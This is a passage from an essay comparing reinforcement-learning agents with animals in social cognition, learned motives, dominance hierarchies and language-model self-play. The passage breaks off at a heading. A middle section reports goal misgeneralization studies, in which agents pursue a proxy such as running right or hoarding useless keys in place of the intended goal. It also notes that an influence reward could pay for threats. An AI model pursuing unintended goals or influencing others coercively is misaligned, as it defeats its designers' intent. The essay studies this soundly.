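*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes five single-agent tests that used the actions and most of the objects of hide-and-seek. The researchers compared agents trained in hide-and-seek with agents trained on a reward for curiosity and with networks that started from random parameters.

| Test | Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
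|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes slide out of sight, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than curious agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both |
| Building from a blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
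| Shelter building | Enclose a fixed cylinder with boxes | Same final score as untrained networks, but slightly slower to learn |

In every test except counting, the agents trained further on the new task, so the results measure how much their earlier experience helped them learn, not whether they could solve a problem without further training. For counting, the researchers left the agent's network unchanged and trained a small extra network to read the answer from the agent's memory. The boxes were behind walls by then, so the agent had to remember objects it could no longer see.

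Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were "entangled". On this view, hide-and-seek gave the agents useful ways of representing their surroundings, which helped in three of the tests, but the skills were hard to separate from the game. For example, the parameters that steer a box into a doorway may also respond to how much time is left in the preparation phase, before the seekers can move. The tests had no such phase, and the researchers set the inputs about it to zero, so an agent might have to relearn how to steer a box.

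The shelter test is the most revealing because it closely resembled what the hiders had practised. The researchers traced 100 lines from the walls of the room to the cylinder, and the agent lost a little reward for every line that the boxes did not block. A hider had already used boxes to block lines of sight in hundreds of millions of games. If it had learned something general about what boxes are for, it should have started well ahead of an untrained network.

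The hiders' poor result is partly excusable. They had learned to protect themselves rather than a cylinder, and the test took place in an empty room with no inner walls to build against. The researchers had also replaced the last layer of the network with random numbers, so the agent had to relearn how to turn its internal state into actions. But they did this in all the tests that involved further training, and people don't usually say an agent understands a tool if its knowledge saves no time on such a similar job.

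The researchers also tested agents from each of the six phases. On lock and return, agents from later phases did better, and those from the last phase scored 20% higher than those from the first. On the two building tests, agents from the chasing phase, which had not yet learned to use any objects, did about as well as the rest. Agents from the chasing phase were far better at counting than any other group, and later agents lost the ability. The autocurriculum therefore seems to have improved memory and navigation, but not building in general. These are small differences between a few training runs, so they cannot support a much stronger conclusion.

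The agents coped better with larger versions of their game than with new rules. They had trained with up to three hiders and two ramps, and the hiders' reward fell only gradually when the researchers added more of either. In a variant where hiders had to keep seekers away from food, the hiders learned to push the seekers into a corner before the seekers could move, and then to wall them in with boxes. The researchers had not expected this strategy, but it took about 70 billion steps of training in the new game, so it came more from the training process than from the inventiveness of any trained agent.

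### What a rival can see

*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment to deny conspecifics access* describes chimpanzees changing their surroundings to keep food from others, much as the hiders lock away the ramps. An animal that does this may be thinking about its rivals' minds or only about their likely movements, and researchers have spent decades trying to tell the two apart.

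The best-known experiment is by Hare, Call and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000). A subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee waited on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food. The dominant normally takes all the food it can see. One piece lay in the open and the other behind a small barrier, where only the subordinate could see it. Subordinates went for the hidden piece much more often.

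Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, goes through the controls that make this result persuasive:

- The subordinate might have reacted to the dominant's movements. The researchers gave it a head start, so that it had to choose before the dominant came in, and in one version they also closed the dominant's door. Subordinates still preferred the hidden food.
- It might have preferred food beside a barrier. When the barrier was transparent, subordinates chose the two pieces equally often.
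- It might have learned during the experiment which choice paid off. But subordinates did no better in later trials than in earlier ones.

Later experiments changed the problem. Subordinates avoided hidden food if the dominant had watched someone hide it, but took it if a dominant that had not been watching replaced the first. When chimpanzees competed with a human, they preferred to reach through an opaque tunnel instead of a clear one. If the human was looking elsewhere, they chose food they could approach silently, apparently extending the skill from what a competitor could see to what it could hear.

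These results have not ended the argument. *Vicarious representation* notes that other researchers disputed the original experiment, though a later one with adequate controls confirmed it. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* explains the usual objection that an animal could follow rules about behaviour, such as expecting a rival to approach food if the rival's eyes are open and its body faces the food. With enough such rules, the animal might pass many tests without any concept of seeing.

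One way to address the objection is to hide the rival, so that the animal has no eyes or posture to read. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* reports that ravens took account of what an unseen competitor could see, apparently by generalising from their own experience. But as a group they failed to allow for the limited view from a particular peephole. Dogs did not pass a comparable test, according to the title of the dog study. Great apes have also consistently failed tests in which they must act on another individual's false belief, for instance about where food is.

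Chimpanzees therefore seem to keep track of what a rival has seen and to use this information flexibly, but this does not show that they think about minds as people do.

### The same problem on a grid

Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a simple version of the chimpanzee experiment. A subordinate agent moves around a grid that contains one piece of food and a dominant agent. It gains 1,000 points for eating the food if the dominant agent cannot see it, and loses 1,000, representing punishment, if the dominant agent can. It also loses 0.1 points with each step. After 20 million steps of training, the most successful agent took the food in 93% of cases where it was safe and left it alone in 99% of cases where it was not.

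An agent that never moved would leave watched food alone every time, so the 93% is the more informative figure. But an agent could reach even that without any concept of seeing. The dominant stands still and sees everything in the half of the grid it faces, because there are no barriers. If it faces north, food to the south is safe. The agent can solve the whole task with one such rule for each of the four directions. In the chimpanzee experiments, barriers separated food the dominant could see from food that was merely in front of it, but nothing in this experiment does.

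The test situations were not new to the agent either. A game lasted at most 100 steps, so training included at least 200,000 games. The grid had about 26,400 possible starting arrangements, so the agent had seen each one more than seven times on average before the researchers tested it on all of them. The chimpanzees received no training on the task.

Psychologists use "level 1" for the ability to work out what another individual sees, which children and chimpanzees can do in tests without practice. Labash and colleagues instead call their agents' ability "level 0", meaning that the agents show the same behaviour but only after extensive training on one task.

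The ability did not come from an autocurriculum either. The dominant agent never learned, so it could not get better at finding food or catching thieves, and the designers built the punishment into the reward. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that depends on where another individual is looking. It leaves open whether rivalry between learners would produce that behaviour, and whether the behaviour would persist under the controls that the chimpanzees passed.

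### Inside the capture-the-flag agents

Researchers can also examine the internal states of artificial agents. Jaderberg and colleagues listed 200 yes-or-no facts about their capture-the-flag games, such as whether the agent had the flag or had recently seen its teammate. They then checked whether a simple statistical model could predict each fact from the agent's internal state.

The model could read many of these facts. For example, it scored 91% for the main agents and 70% for agents trained by ordinary self-play when detecting whether both flags were on the ground away from their bases (guessing scores 50% and perfect discrimination scores 100%). Facts about the agent's own base became readable first, then facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later facts about tagging and the teammate's situation.

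The agents learned to represent parts of the game without being trained to do so. One artificial neuron was active only when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. Jaderberg and colleagues compare it to concept cells, neurons in the brain that respond to a particular concept. After 45,000 games such information was spread over many neurons, and by about 200,000 a single neuron carried it. The agents also had a separate memory. Once they had found the entrances to the two bases on an indoor map, they mostly retrieved memories formed at those entrances.

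This is good evidence that the agents had learned more than a list of reactions to what was on the screen. But information can be present in a network without affecting what the agent does. Labash and colleagues trained four versions of their agent, which differed in how they received information and chose directions. In three of them, the researchers could use a simple model to decode from the network whether the dominant saw the food. Only one version did the task well, so at least two had the crucial information but used it poorly. To show that an agent relies on a neuron, researchers would have to change the neuron's activity and see whether the agent's behaviour changed too.

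The facts were also mostly about flags, places and recent events. A neuron signalling that a teammate has the flag does not signal what the teammate knows or intends. But the agents did work well with unfamiliar partners. In the tournament, only people with an agent as a teammate beat a pair of agents, and they won just 5% of those games. The agents had not played with human partners before, though they had always played the same game.

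### Learning by watching

Animals that live in groups can save effort by watching skilled companions. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents would start doing this if they simply shared a world with experts. The experts had no reason to teach, and no agent gained from another's reward.

The world contains three identical tiles that agents must visit in an order that changes from game to game. An agent earns 1 for the first tile it reaches and for each correct tile after that, and loses 1.5 for each wrong one. When it leaves the first tile, it has an even chance of guessing right, so a guess earns (1 − 1.5) / 2 = −0.25 on average. An agent that remembered its mistakes would soon recover this loss, but one that only guesses earns more by stopping after the first tile. Agents trained alone all learned to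 visit one tile, then avoid the rest.

Ordinary agents trained beside experts learned the same thing. The experts showed them the solution, but the learning method made little use of it. If an agent watches an expert unlock a door but never reaches the goal itself, it earns no reward, so a policy gradient leaves its network unchanged and it learns nothing from what it saw.

Ndousse and colleagues therefore also trained the network to predict what the agent would see next. An agent cannot do this well without anticipating what the expert will do, so it now learned from watching even when it earned no reward. They also made the penalty for mistakes high enough to discourage independent exploration, and gave each agent a colour that changed from red to blue as it collected rewards. They modelled the colour change on prestige, since people and some animals prefer to copy successful individuals.

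With these changes, most training runs produced agents that outperformed their experts. The agents waited while the expert found the right order and took the penalties for its mistakes, then followed the expert. They also followed new experts in a four-tile version of the task and in mazes they had never seen. Agents trained to imitate recorded expert behaviour did poorly in these new settings, because the recordings covered only the original task.

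At first the agents came to depend on company, and their performance alone got worse. The researchers corrected this by switching one agent to playing 75% of its games alone. It then did better by itself than agents that had always trained alone. As with the swimming larvae in Clamity, an ability gained through social experience lasted after the others had gone. But the agent learned from experts that could already solve the task, not through an arms race.

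### Remembering a demonstration

Following an expert is easier than remembering what it did. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, moved the task into a three-dimensional world with obstacles and rough ground, and measured whether agents kept what they had seen. If E is the expert's score and A is the agent's score with the expert present throughout, for the first half only, or not at all, their measure is

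CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ (A_half − A_solo) / E

Suppose the expert scores 20 and the agent scores 0 on its own. An agent that can only follow scores 20 if the expert stays and 10 if the expert leaves halfway, which gives 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route scores 20 both times, which gives 1. An agent that scores just as well without the expert gets 0.

In a simple version of the world, the measure rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow an expert, then to nearly 1 as it learned to remember. It then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to find the correct order by experiment, without help. Agents that never met an expert did not reach this stage, so copying others had led the agent to learn to solve the problem alone.

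This too needed several additions. The agent needed a memory, and a programmed expert had to be present only some of the time. During training, the network also had to predict the expert's position, which made it pay attention to the expert. In the more complicated worlds, a program had to increase the difficulty gradually. When the researchers removed any one of the first three additions, the agents copied less well or never learned to copy. Bhoopchand and colleagues compare the additions to features of animal life, such as the tendency of human infants to attend to biological movement. The comparison is reasonable, but evolution had to produce those tendencies in animals, whereas the researchers supplied them here.

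The researchers also used a control from animal studies. Each route could be completed in either direction, and the expert demonstrated one of them. In 1,000 trials, the agent completed circuits only in the direction it had seen. This rules out the possibility that the expert's presence merely encouraged the agent, which then found the route on its own.

The agent also copied mistakes. When the expert demonstrated a wrong route, the agent followed it and kept taking it after the expert had left, despite the penalties. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to training with experts that were almost always right, and suggest that training with unreliable ones might teach agents to choose whom to copy. They also could not tell whether the agent remembered the order of the goals or only a path through space. Moving the goals when the expert leaves would distinguish the two.

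*Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning* (Ha and Jeong, 2023) seems to contradict the finding that agents need so much help. In each round, 100 agents searched for good solutions to an abstract puzzle, and each saw the solutions and scores of three others. Each agent was rewarded only for its own score. The agents began by guessing, then learned to copy the most common solution, and later the best one. Finally, they learned to copy only when another agent was doing better, and otherwise to search at random.

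The results are compatible, because Ha and Jeong gave their agents information that the other agents had to extract for themselves. Their agents received a list of solutions with scores, which showed what others had done and how well it had worked. An agent in a maze sees another figure moving about, and has to learn that the figure matters before it can learn anything from it. Reinforcement learning can teach agents when to copy, but on its own it is much less able to teach them how to learn by watching others.

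Copying also cannot produce abilities that nobody in the group has, which Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues raise as an objection to social learning as a route to endless invention. Ha and Jeong's agents partly avoided this problem when some went back to random search, which gave the others something new to copy. But all 100 agents used the same policy, so they pooled their experience as the hide-and-seek agents did, which animals cannot do.

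### Narrow in a different way

Animals can have narrow abilities too. Ravens can take account of a competitor they cannot see but misjudge the view from a peephole, and chimpanzees that outwit a rival fail tests of false belief. Animals differ from these agents in how far their skills extend. Chimpanzees applied what they knew about rivals to tests involving humans, tunnels and noise, without practising those tests. The agents coped with new maps, extra hiders and unfamiliar experts, which were variations on their training, but building forts did not help them learn to put a shelter round a cylinder.

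This profile fits specialised skill better than animal-like thought. However, the experiments do not fairly test what social training could produce, because the agents in each one had practised only one kind of game. When experimenters test a chimpanzee, they are testing what it has already learned from years of dealing with companions.

For a closer comparison, researchers could train agents for a long time among rivals that also learn, in many kinds of contest over food, and then stop all training. They could then place an opaque barrier in front of one piece of food for the first time, and later replace it with a transparent one. An agent that had learned only to avoid food in front of a rival would treat the two barriers alike.

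## Did the agents acquire motives like those of animals?

The agents' narrow skills do not settle whether they want anything, since dogs that cannot work out what an unseen rival sees still want its food. When a hider locks every box before the seekers can move, saying that it wants to be safe conflates its reward, its behaviour and its possible motive. The reward is the number used to train it, +1 for each step in which no seeker could see a hider. The behaviour is locking boxes, which earned more of that reward. A motive would be a lasting disposition to stay out of sight, which would make the hider lock boxes when this kept it hidden and do something else when it didn't.

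### How to test a hider

Psychologists have a standard test for telling a habit from the pursuit of a goal. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes how researchers in the 1980s began training rats to work for food and then spoiling the food, for instance by pairing it with an injection that made the rats ill. A rat stops working if it was pursuing the food but carries on if it was acting out of habit. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports a gentler version, in which mice drank their fill of one flavour of liquid food before the test. Mice with limited training pressed a lever less if they had worked for that flavour. The lever delivered nothing during the test, so the mice could not have been learning from new rewards. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* explains that repetition can turn such actions into habits, and a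 hider has repeated its actions over hundreds of millions of games.

Researchers cannot satiate a hider, because it has no internal state like hunger that could make hiding worth less, and it does not observe its reward. But they can change the setting and see what the agent still pursues.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, in which it earned reward only by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, because it had learned to go right. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that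 agents could cope with a coin anywhere in the level if its position had varied within the last fifth of the level during training.

Another of their games is closer to the hider's situation. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. A hider might similarly go on locking boxes that no longer matter.

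Two changes to hide-and-seek could distinguish between the possibilities. In the first, there is solid cover nearby and the boxes become transparent, so a hider in its fort would see the seekers through them. In the second, the hider is already behind solid cover, and the seekers can plainly see one unlocked box but cannot use it.

| What the hider learned | Transparent boxes | Unlocked box in the open |
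|---|---|---|
| A routine for the preparation phase | Stays in its fort | Leaves the box alone once the phase is over |
| To seek locked boxes | Locks the boxes as usual | Goes out to lock it |
| To seek to be out of sight | Moves to solid cover | Stays hidden |

The researchers would first have to check that the hider could reach the cover, because Langosco and colleagues distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that fails. They would also need several such changes, since more than one goal can fit the same behaviour. For example, the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, and only further experiments favoured the simpler explanation that it was moving to the right. A hider that passed these tests would have a lasting disposition to stay out of sight, which is a motive in the sense used here, though it need not feel anything.

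*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* reports no test of this kind. Its five transfer tests gave the agents new tasks, so they measured the agents' abilities rather than what the agents would keep seeking.

### Where rewards come from

In animals, evolution shaped the reward system as well as the behaviour. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a calculation. They separate fitness, which measures how well a whole life went, from reward, which the agent learns from during that life. The best reward function is the one that maximises

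E[F(h)]

where h is the history of an agent that learns from that reward function, F(h) is its fitness, and E is the average over the environments it might be born into.

The best reward does not have to resemble fitness. In one experiment, an agent lived in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating kept hunger away for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to fitness. Water added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and thirst returned about ten steps after a drink. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave −0.05 for each step the agent was both hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for hunger alone, in effect an extra penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Agents that learned from it were fitter than any that learned from rewards based on fitness alone. The penalty also had to be about the right size, because some reward functions made quenching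 thirst so attractive that the agent did not eat enough.

A second experiment produced something like play. Food was kept in closed boxes, and it escaped from an opened box unless the agent ate it at once. In one version, there was no food for the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions rewarded opening boxes anyway, so the agent spent that time opening empty ones and was ready when the food appeared. Singh and colleagues chose the possible rewards and searched them exhaustively, so their results show which rewards selection would favour, not how easily evolution would find them.

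Hide-and-seek's designers fixed the reward, so no process compared hiders that learned from different rewards and kept the more successful kind. The capture-the-flag agents did go through such a process, although designers had listed the 13 events that could earn internal reward.

An agent trained on a fixed reward can still acquire a goal of its own, as happened in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues compare such goals to people's concern for food and love, which evolution favoured because they helped people leave descendants. But inherited rewards also let an animal keep learning. An animal born with a dislike of thirst can learn new ways to find water wherever it lives, whereas a hider whose training has ended can only use what it has already learned.

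### Designing guilt, envy and influence

Some researchers have written social preferences directly into the reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula from economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes. With N agents, agent i learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

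The α term lowers an agent's reward when others do better, which the researchers loosely call envy. The β term lowers it when others do worse, which they call guilt. Suppose one agent in a group of five has earned 10 and the others 5 each. With the values that worked best, an α of 5 and a β of 0.05, each poorer agent's reward falls from 5 to −1.25 and the richer agent's falls from 10 to 9.75. The games compared running totals of recent rewards, because agents rarely eat at the same moment.

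Five agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, as in the shared orchard that Perolat and colleagues studied. In either game, an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50.

Ordinary agents did badly at both Cleanup and Harvest. With guilt, groups solved Cleanup by settling into a pattern in which two agents cleaned regularly. Envy did not help there, since fining an idle agent does not clean anything. In Harvest, a single envious agent could preserve the orchard by fining those who took too much, although the group lost a great deal to fines. When the researchers delayed the extra reward, its benefit disappeared. The reward seems to have worked by giving agents an immediate reason to avoid harm that would appear only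 much later.

The preferences could also work against an agent's own harvest. In a simpler game, one agent had all the apples and could press a button to send its remaining apples to another room. Guilty agents pressed it and ordinary agents did not. In another game, an agent with fewer apples could remove its neighbour's without gaining any, and envious agents did so. In both games the agents were increasing a reward that already contained the designers' formula, although their behaviour looks like generosity and spite. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether such preferences would evolve by themselves.

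Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead rewarded agents for affecting what others did. After each action, the method estimates how a neighbour would have behaved if the agent had acted differently, and the reward grows with the difference. For example, suppose a neighbour would turn left half the time on average, but turns left 90% of the time after what the agent has just done. The reward is then

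0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

and it would be 0 if the neighbour took no notice.

Groups with the influence reward collected more apples in both Cleanup and Harvest. In one Cleanup game, the agent with this reward moved only when it was going after an apple, so others could learn from its movements that there was an apple beyond their view. Jaques and colleagues warn that an agent might also influence others in ways that do not help them. The formula does not reward helpful influence more than any other kind, so a threat could earn as much as a signal. The agents learned how to influence others, but the designers had chosen to reward them for it.

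### Letting selection choose the reward

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) left more of that decision to selection. Their agents played Cleanup and Harvest in groups of five drawn from a population of 50. A small "reward network" took in all five players' recent rewards and produced an extra reward for the agent. The agents learned their policies during the games, while the reward networks evolved over a longer period.

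When each agent had its own reward network and met partners at random, the networks evolved to produce selfish behavior. Groups of these agents did no better at Cleanup than agents without reward networks, and only moderately better at Harvest. A network that made its agent clean would have helped four competitors to eat, so it was unlikely to spread. Matching cooperative agents with one another solved this problem, as did giving all five players in a game the same reward network and selecting networks by the group's total reward. Groups with shared networks did about as well as those with the handmade guilt and envy terms, even when partners met at random.

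The networks that evolved for the two games differed. In Cleanup, it was enough for an agent to find other agents' rewards rewarding. The Harvest network was more complicated, perhaps because agents there also had to stop others from taking too much. Evolving these networks comes closer to the evolution of a social motive than using a formula that designers write by hand. However, the researchers chose to supply information about everyone's rewards and decided that the group's total reward should count. The difference between the networks also suggests that each suited one game, whereas an animal's sympathy can apply in many situations.

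### Fear

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) provides the best evidence for something like an animal motive. Its simulation contained up to 450 prey and 50 predators, which gained energy by eating, used it up over time, and died or reproduced depending on how much they had. As in the earlier *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), no central program chose which agents reproduced. Every newborn learned its behaviour from scratch and inherited only four numbers, which set its rewards for eating, moving, being close to prey and being close to predators. If the number for predators is −20, for example, a prey agent loses 2 points of reward for each step in which it faces a predator at the closest range.

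Prey cannot learn from being killed, but evolution can still give them a motive to avoid predators. In three of the five main runs, most prey evolved a negative weight for predators. In the other two, most evolved a positive weight for predators and a strong positive weight for being near other prey. The two types coexisted in one run, where one lineage lived in larger groups and the other was more solitary and turned away from predators more sharply. The solitary lineage eventually became more numerous. When the researchers made hunting easier by giving predators larger mouths, the prey evolved both a stronger fear of predators and a stronger attraction to other prey.

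Danger alone did not produce fear. When Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pits that drained 10 units of energy from an agent, agents evolved a positive weight for pits in all five runs in which the population survived. However, food tended to collect around the pits, and a well-fed agent could survive falling in. Because the pits differed from predators in several ways, the experiment cannot show that the lack of hunting caused this result.

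A negative weight is far simpler than fear in an animal, but it works as a motive because it stays with the agent for life and can lead it to learn whatever means of escape its surroundings allow. A hider that runs from a seeker only looks afraid. Being caught did it no lasting harm, and no experiment has tested whether it would avoid seekers that could not reduce its reward. The prey's fear is also weak evidence about social life, because predators belong to another species.

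### Attachment

Some prey evolved a liking for company, which is the closest result to attachment. This liking seems to have depended on predators, since agents in the world with pits evolved to dislike one another's company. This fits Dunbar and Shultz's view that danger holds primate groups together.

But the reward depended only on how close the nearest prey was, whichever prey that was, whereas a young monkey is attached to its mother in particular. The agents that learned to follow experts also stayed close to others, but they gained from the expert's knowledge of the route. None of these experiments tested for attachment by offering an agent a familiar companion and an equally useful stranger, and measuring how much reward it gave up to stay with the companion.

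### Status

Agents can form a pecking order without any reward for rank. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained 300 populations of six agents, giving each agent its own network. The agents met in random pairs every round, and each saw only its opponent's identity before choosing to escalate ("hawk") or yield ("dove"). When a hawk met a dove, the hawk earned 5 and the dove lost 2. Two doves earned nothing, and two hawks lost 10 each.

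The payoffs explain how one agent comes to dominate another. If the opponent escalates with probability p, escalating earns 5 − 15p on average and yielding earns −2p. Escalating is therefore better only when p is below 5/13, or about 38%. Once one agent yields often enough, its opponent does better by escalating, which gives the first agent more reason to yield, so a small early difference can determine which agent dominates.

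Six agents form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible sets of relationships. The 300 populations settled on 248 different sets, and only 17 of those sets contained a cycle in which, for example, A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If each pair had settled its relationship independently, about 98% of the sets would have contained a cycle. What an agent learned from one opponent must therefore have affected how it treated the others, probably because one network controlled all its choices.

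The dominance relationships depended on agents recognizing each other as individuals. The more often the researchers replaced an opponent's identity with a random one, the weaker these relationships became. The dominance order could also persist after most of the agents were replaced. When two experienced agents joined four untrained ones, the relationships among the four newcomers matched those of the original population in a median of 80% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance.

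Rachum and colleagues compare the agents' hierarchies with those of hens and mice. In groups of 12 male mice and of 12 agents, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of a cycle. The resemblance partly results from tuning, since the researchers chose the learning rate that made the agents most similar to the mice.

The agents had no need to seek rank. A dominant agent escalated because it had learned that a particular opponent would yield, and a subordinate yielded because losing 2 is better than losing 10. Neither agent observed its rank, which the researchers use to summarize many separate relationships. Each encounter lasted one round, so training did not directly reward an agent for accepting losses in a fight now to make its opponent yield later. Rachum and colleagues leave such "dominance-seeking" to future work with agents that account for how their opponents learn.

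Rank and reward also went together throughout this game. To show that an agent sought status, researchers would have to separate the two, for instance by offering a new way to gain rank that brought no extra reward. If an agent kept escalating after the prize was gone, that would not show that it sought status, because it might be acting out of habit.

### Aggression

Agents clearly learn to attack when attacking increases their reward, as they did when apples were scarce. The envious agents also destroyed apples they could not have, but their designers had made them lose reward when a neighbour did well. Neither result shows that agents come to enjoy fighting or stay angry with a rival. Showing that would require an agent to seek out fights when it had plenty of food, or to give up reward to harm a particular agent that had harmed it before, even in a new game where revenge brought no advantage.

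### Would more social pressure be enough?

*Toward Evolutionary Autocurricula* argues that a richer social world, with relatives, limited resources and changing populations, could help to create "socially intelligent agents". A similar argument applies to motives. An agent that faces thousands of different social problems cannot easily learn a separate routine for each one. A general disposition, such as staying near allies, might be simpler to learn and useful for more of them. CoinRun gives this argument some support, because agents learned to pursue the coin itself once its position varied.

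Others would reply that animals have motives because they must maintain their bodies and reproduce. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that social situations can drive the evolution of motives beyond basic fear, but their agents also had to conserve energy, could die, and passed their reward functions on to their offspring.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues counts against the strongest version of this reply. Their agents did not get hungry or give birth, yet selection among copied reward networks still made them care about others' rewards. A substitute for reproduction may therefore be enough to produce some social motives, though probably not a fear of death.

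The same experiment also suggests that adding more social pressure would not be enough to give agents motives like those of animals. All the groups in Cleanup faced the same dilemma, but their reward networks evolved to promote selfish behaviour when selection favoured individual success among random partners, and cooperation when it favoured the success of the group.

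## What changes when the learners are language models?

Most of the agents discussed so far began with random networks, so any likeness to animals had to come from their training or from the design of their world. A language model, by contrast, has already learned to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, most of it written by people, before it plays its first game. That text includes quarrels, bargains, apologies, advertisements and advice on poker, because the people who wrote it were social animals writing mainly for one another.

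If a language model bluffs or bargains after training with other agents, it may have learned the skill from that training, or the training may only have brought out something the model had already absorbed from human-written text. Humphrey's social pressures could be the original cause in either case, since they may have shaped the people who wrote the text. But the model would not have needed other agents to learn the skill from that text. To find out what training with other agents adds, researchers have to know what the same model could do beforehand and what it would have gained from similar training without them.

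### Self-play in three small games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on three two-player text games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. In Kuhn poker, each player gets one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king, then decides whether to bet. In Simple Negotiation, the players trade resources that they value differently.

At each turn, the model reads a description of the position, writes out its reasoning and gives a move. The same model, prompted to play the other role, then replies. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Training makes everything the winner wrote, including its reasoning, more likely and everything the loser wrote less likely.

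The two roles are not always equal. In noughts and crosses the first player has an advantage, so a win may owe more to the role than to good play. The researchers therefore keep a separate running average, or baseline, for each role in each game:

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R

Here R is the latest result for that role. Training uses R − b instead of R. If the baselines are 0.2 for the first player and −0.2 for the second, a win counts for 0.8 in the first role and 1.2 in the second, so the model learns more from winning when it was less likely to win.

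Without these baselines, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within 200 training steps, and their mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. The models were still competing against themselves, so competition alone did not keep them reasoning.

Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks, or standard sets of questions. Six covered mathematics, and the other two covered science and general knowledge. For comparison, other copies of each model learned to imitate 25,000 games won by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

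| Model | Average before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Surprisingly, three tiny games improved scores in mathematics, but the large gains all went to "base" models, which have mainly learned to predict text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already trained to follow instructions, gained 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, already trained in reasoning, gained 1.4. Self-play may therefore teach a base model much of what ordinary further training would, such as working through a problem in steps and giving the answer in the expected form.

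The game results fit this reading. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained base model won 17.5% of its matches at noughts and crosses, while a player that moved at random won 24.5%. The base model probably did worse than the random player because it often failed to give a legal move. After self-play, the model won an average of 59.5% of its matches across six games, three of which were new to it. But an instruction-tuned model without this self-play won 57.6%.

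Self-play on Kuhn poker alone brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, almost as high as self-play on all three games together. The whole training run used about 51,000 samples of play, compared with hundreds of millions of games in hide-and-seek. Kuhn poker is a three-card game that contains hardly any mathematics, so the model was probably learning to make better use of what it already knew.

Liu and colleagues looked for habits of reasoning that might have carried over from the games to mathematics. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games they examined and 71% of its mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. This is reasonable evidence of transfer, but both methods are common in textbooks, so the games may have encouraged the model to use methods it had already learned.

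### Opponents that never learn

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the opponent had to improve. They trained copies of the model against a player that moved at random and against two fixed language models. Performance collapsed with the random player. With the fixed models, it rose but levelled off below what self-play reached. The copy that trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite won none of its games at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384, whereas the win rate in self-play stayed between 50% and 53%. They conclude that the extra gain came from the steadily improving opponent rather than from practice at the games.

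This comparison is useful, but it also changes how well matched the players were at the start. A model that loses every game learns almost nothing about which moves were better, like the beginner who trains against a grandmaster. By step 384 the model was still losing more than a third of its games, so it also still had more to learn from that opponent. A frozen copy of the model would be a fairer opponent, because the two would start out equal and only one would improve. The current comparison is better evidence that self-play provides well-matched practice than that it creates an arms race.

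### Rewards that carry no information

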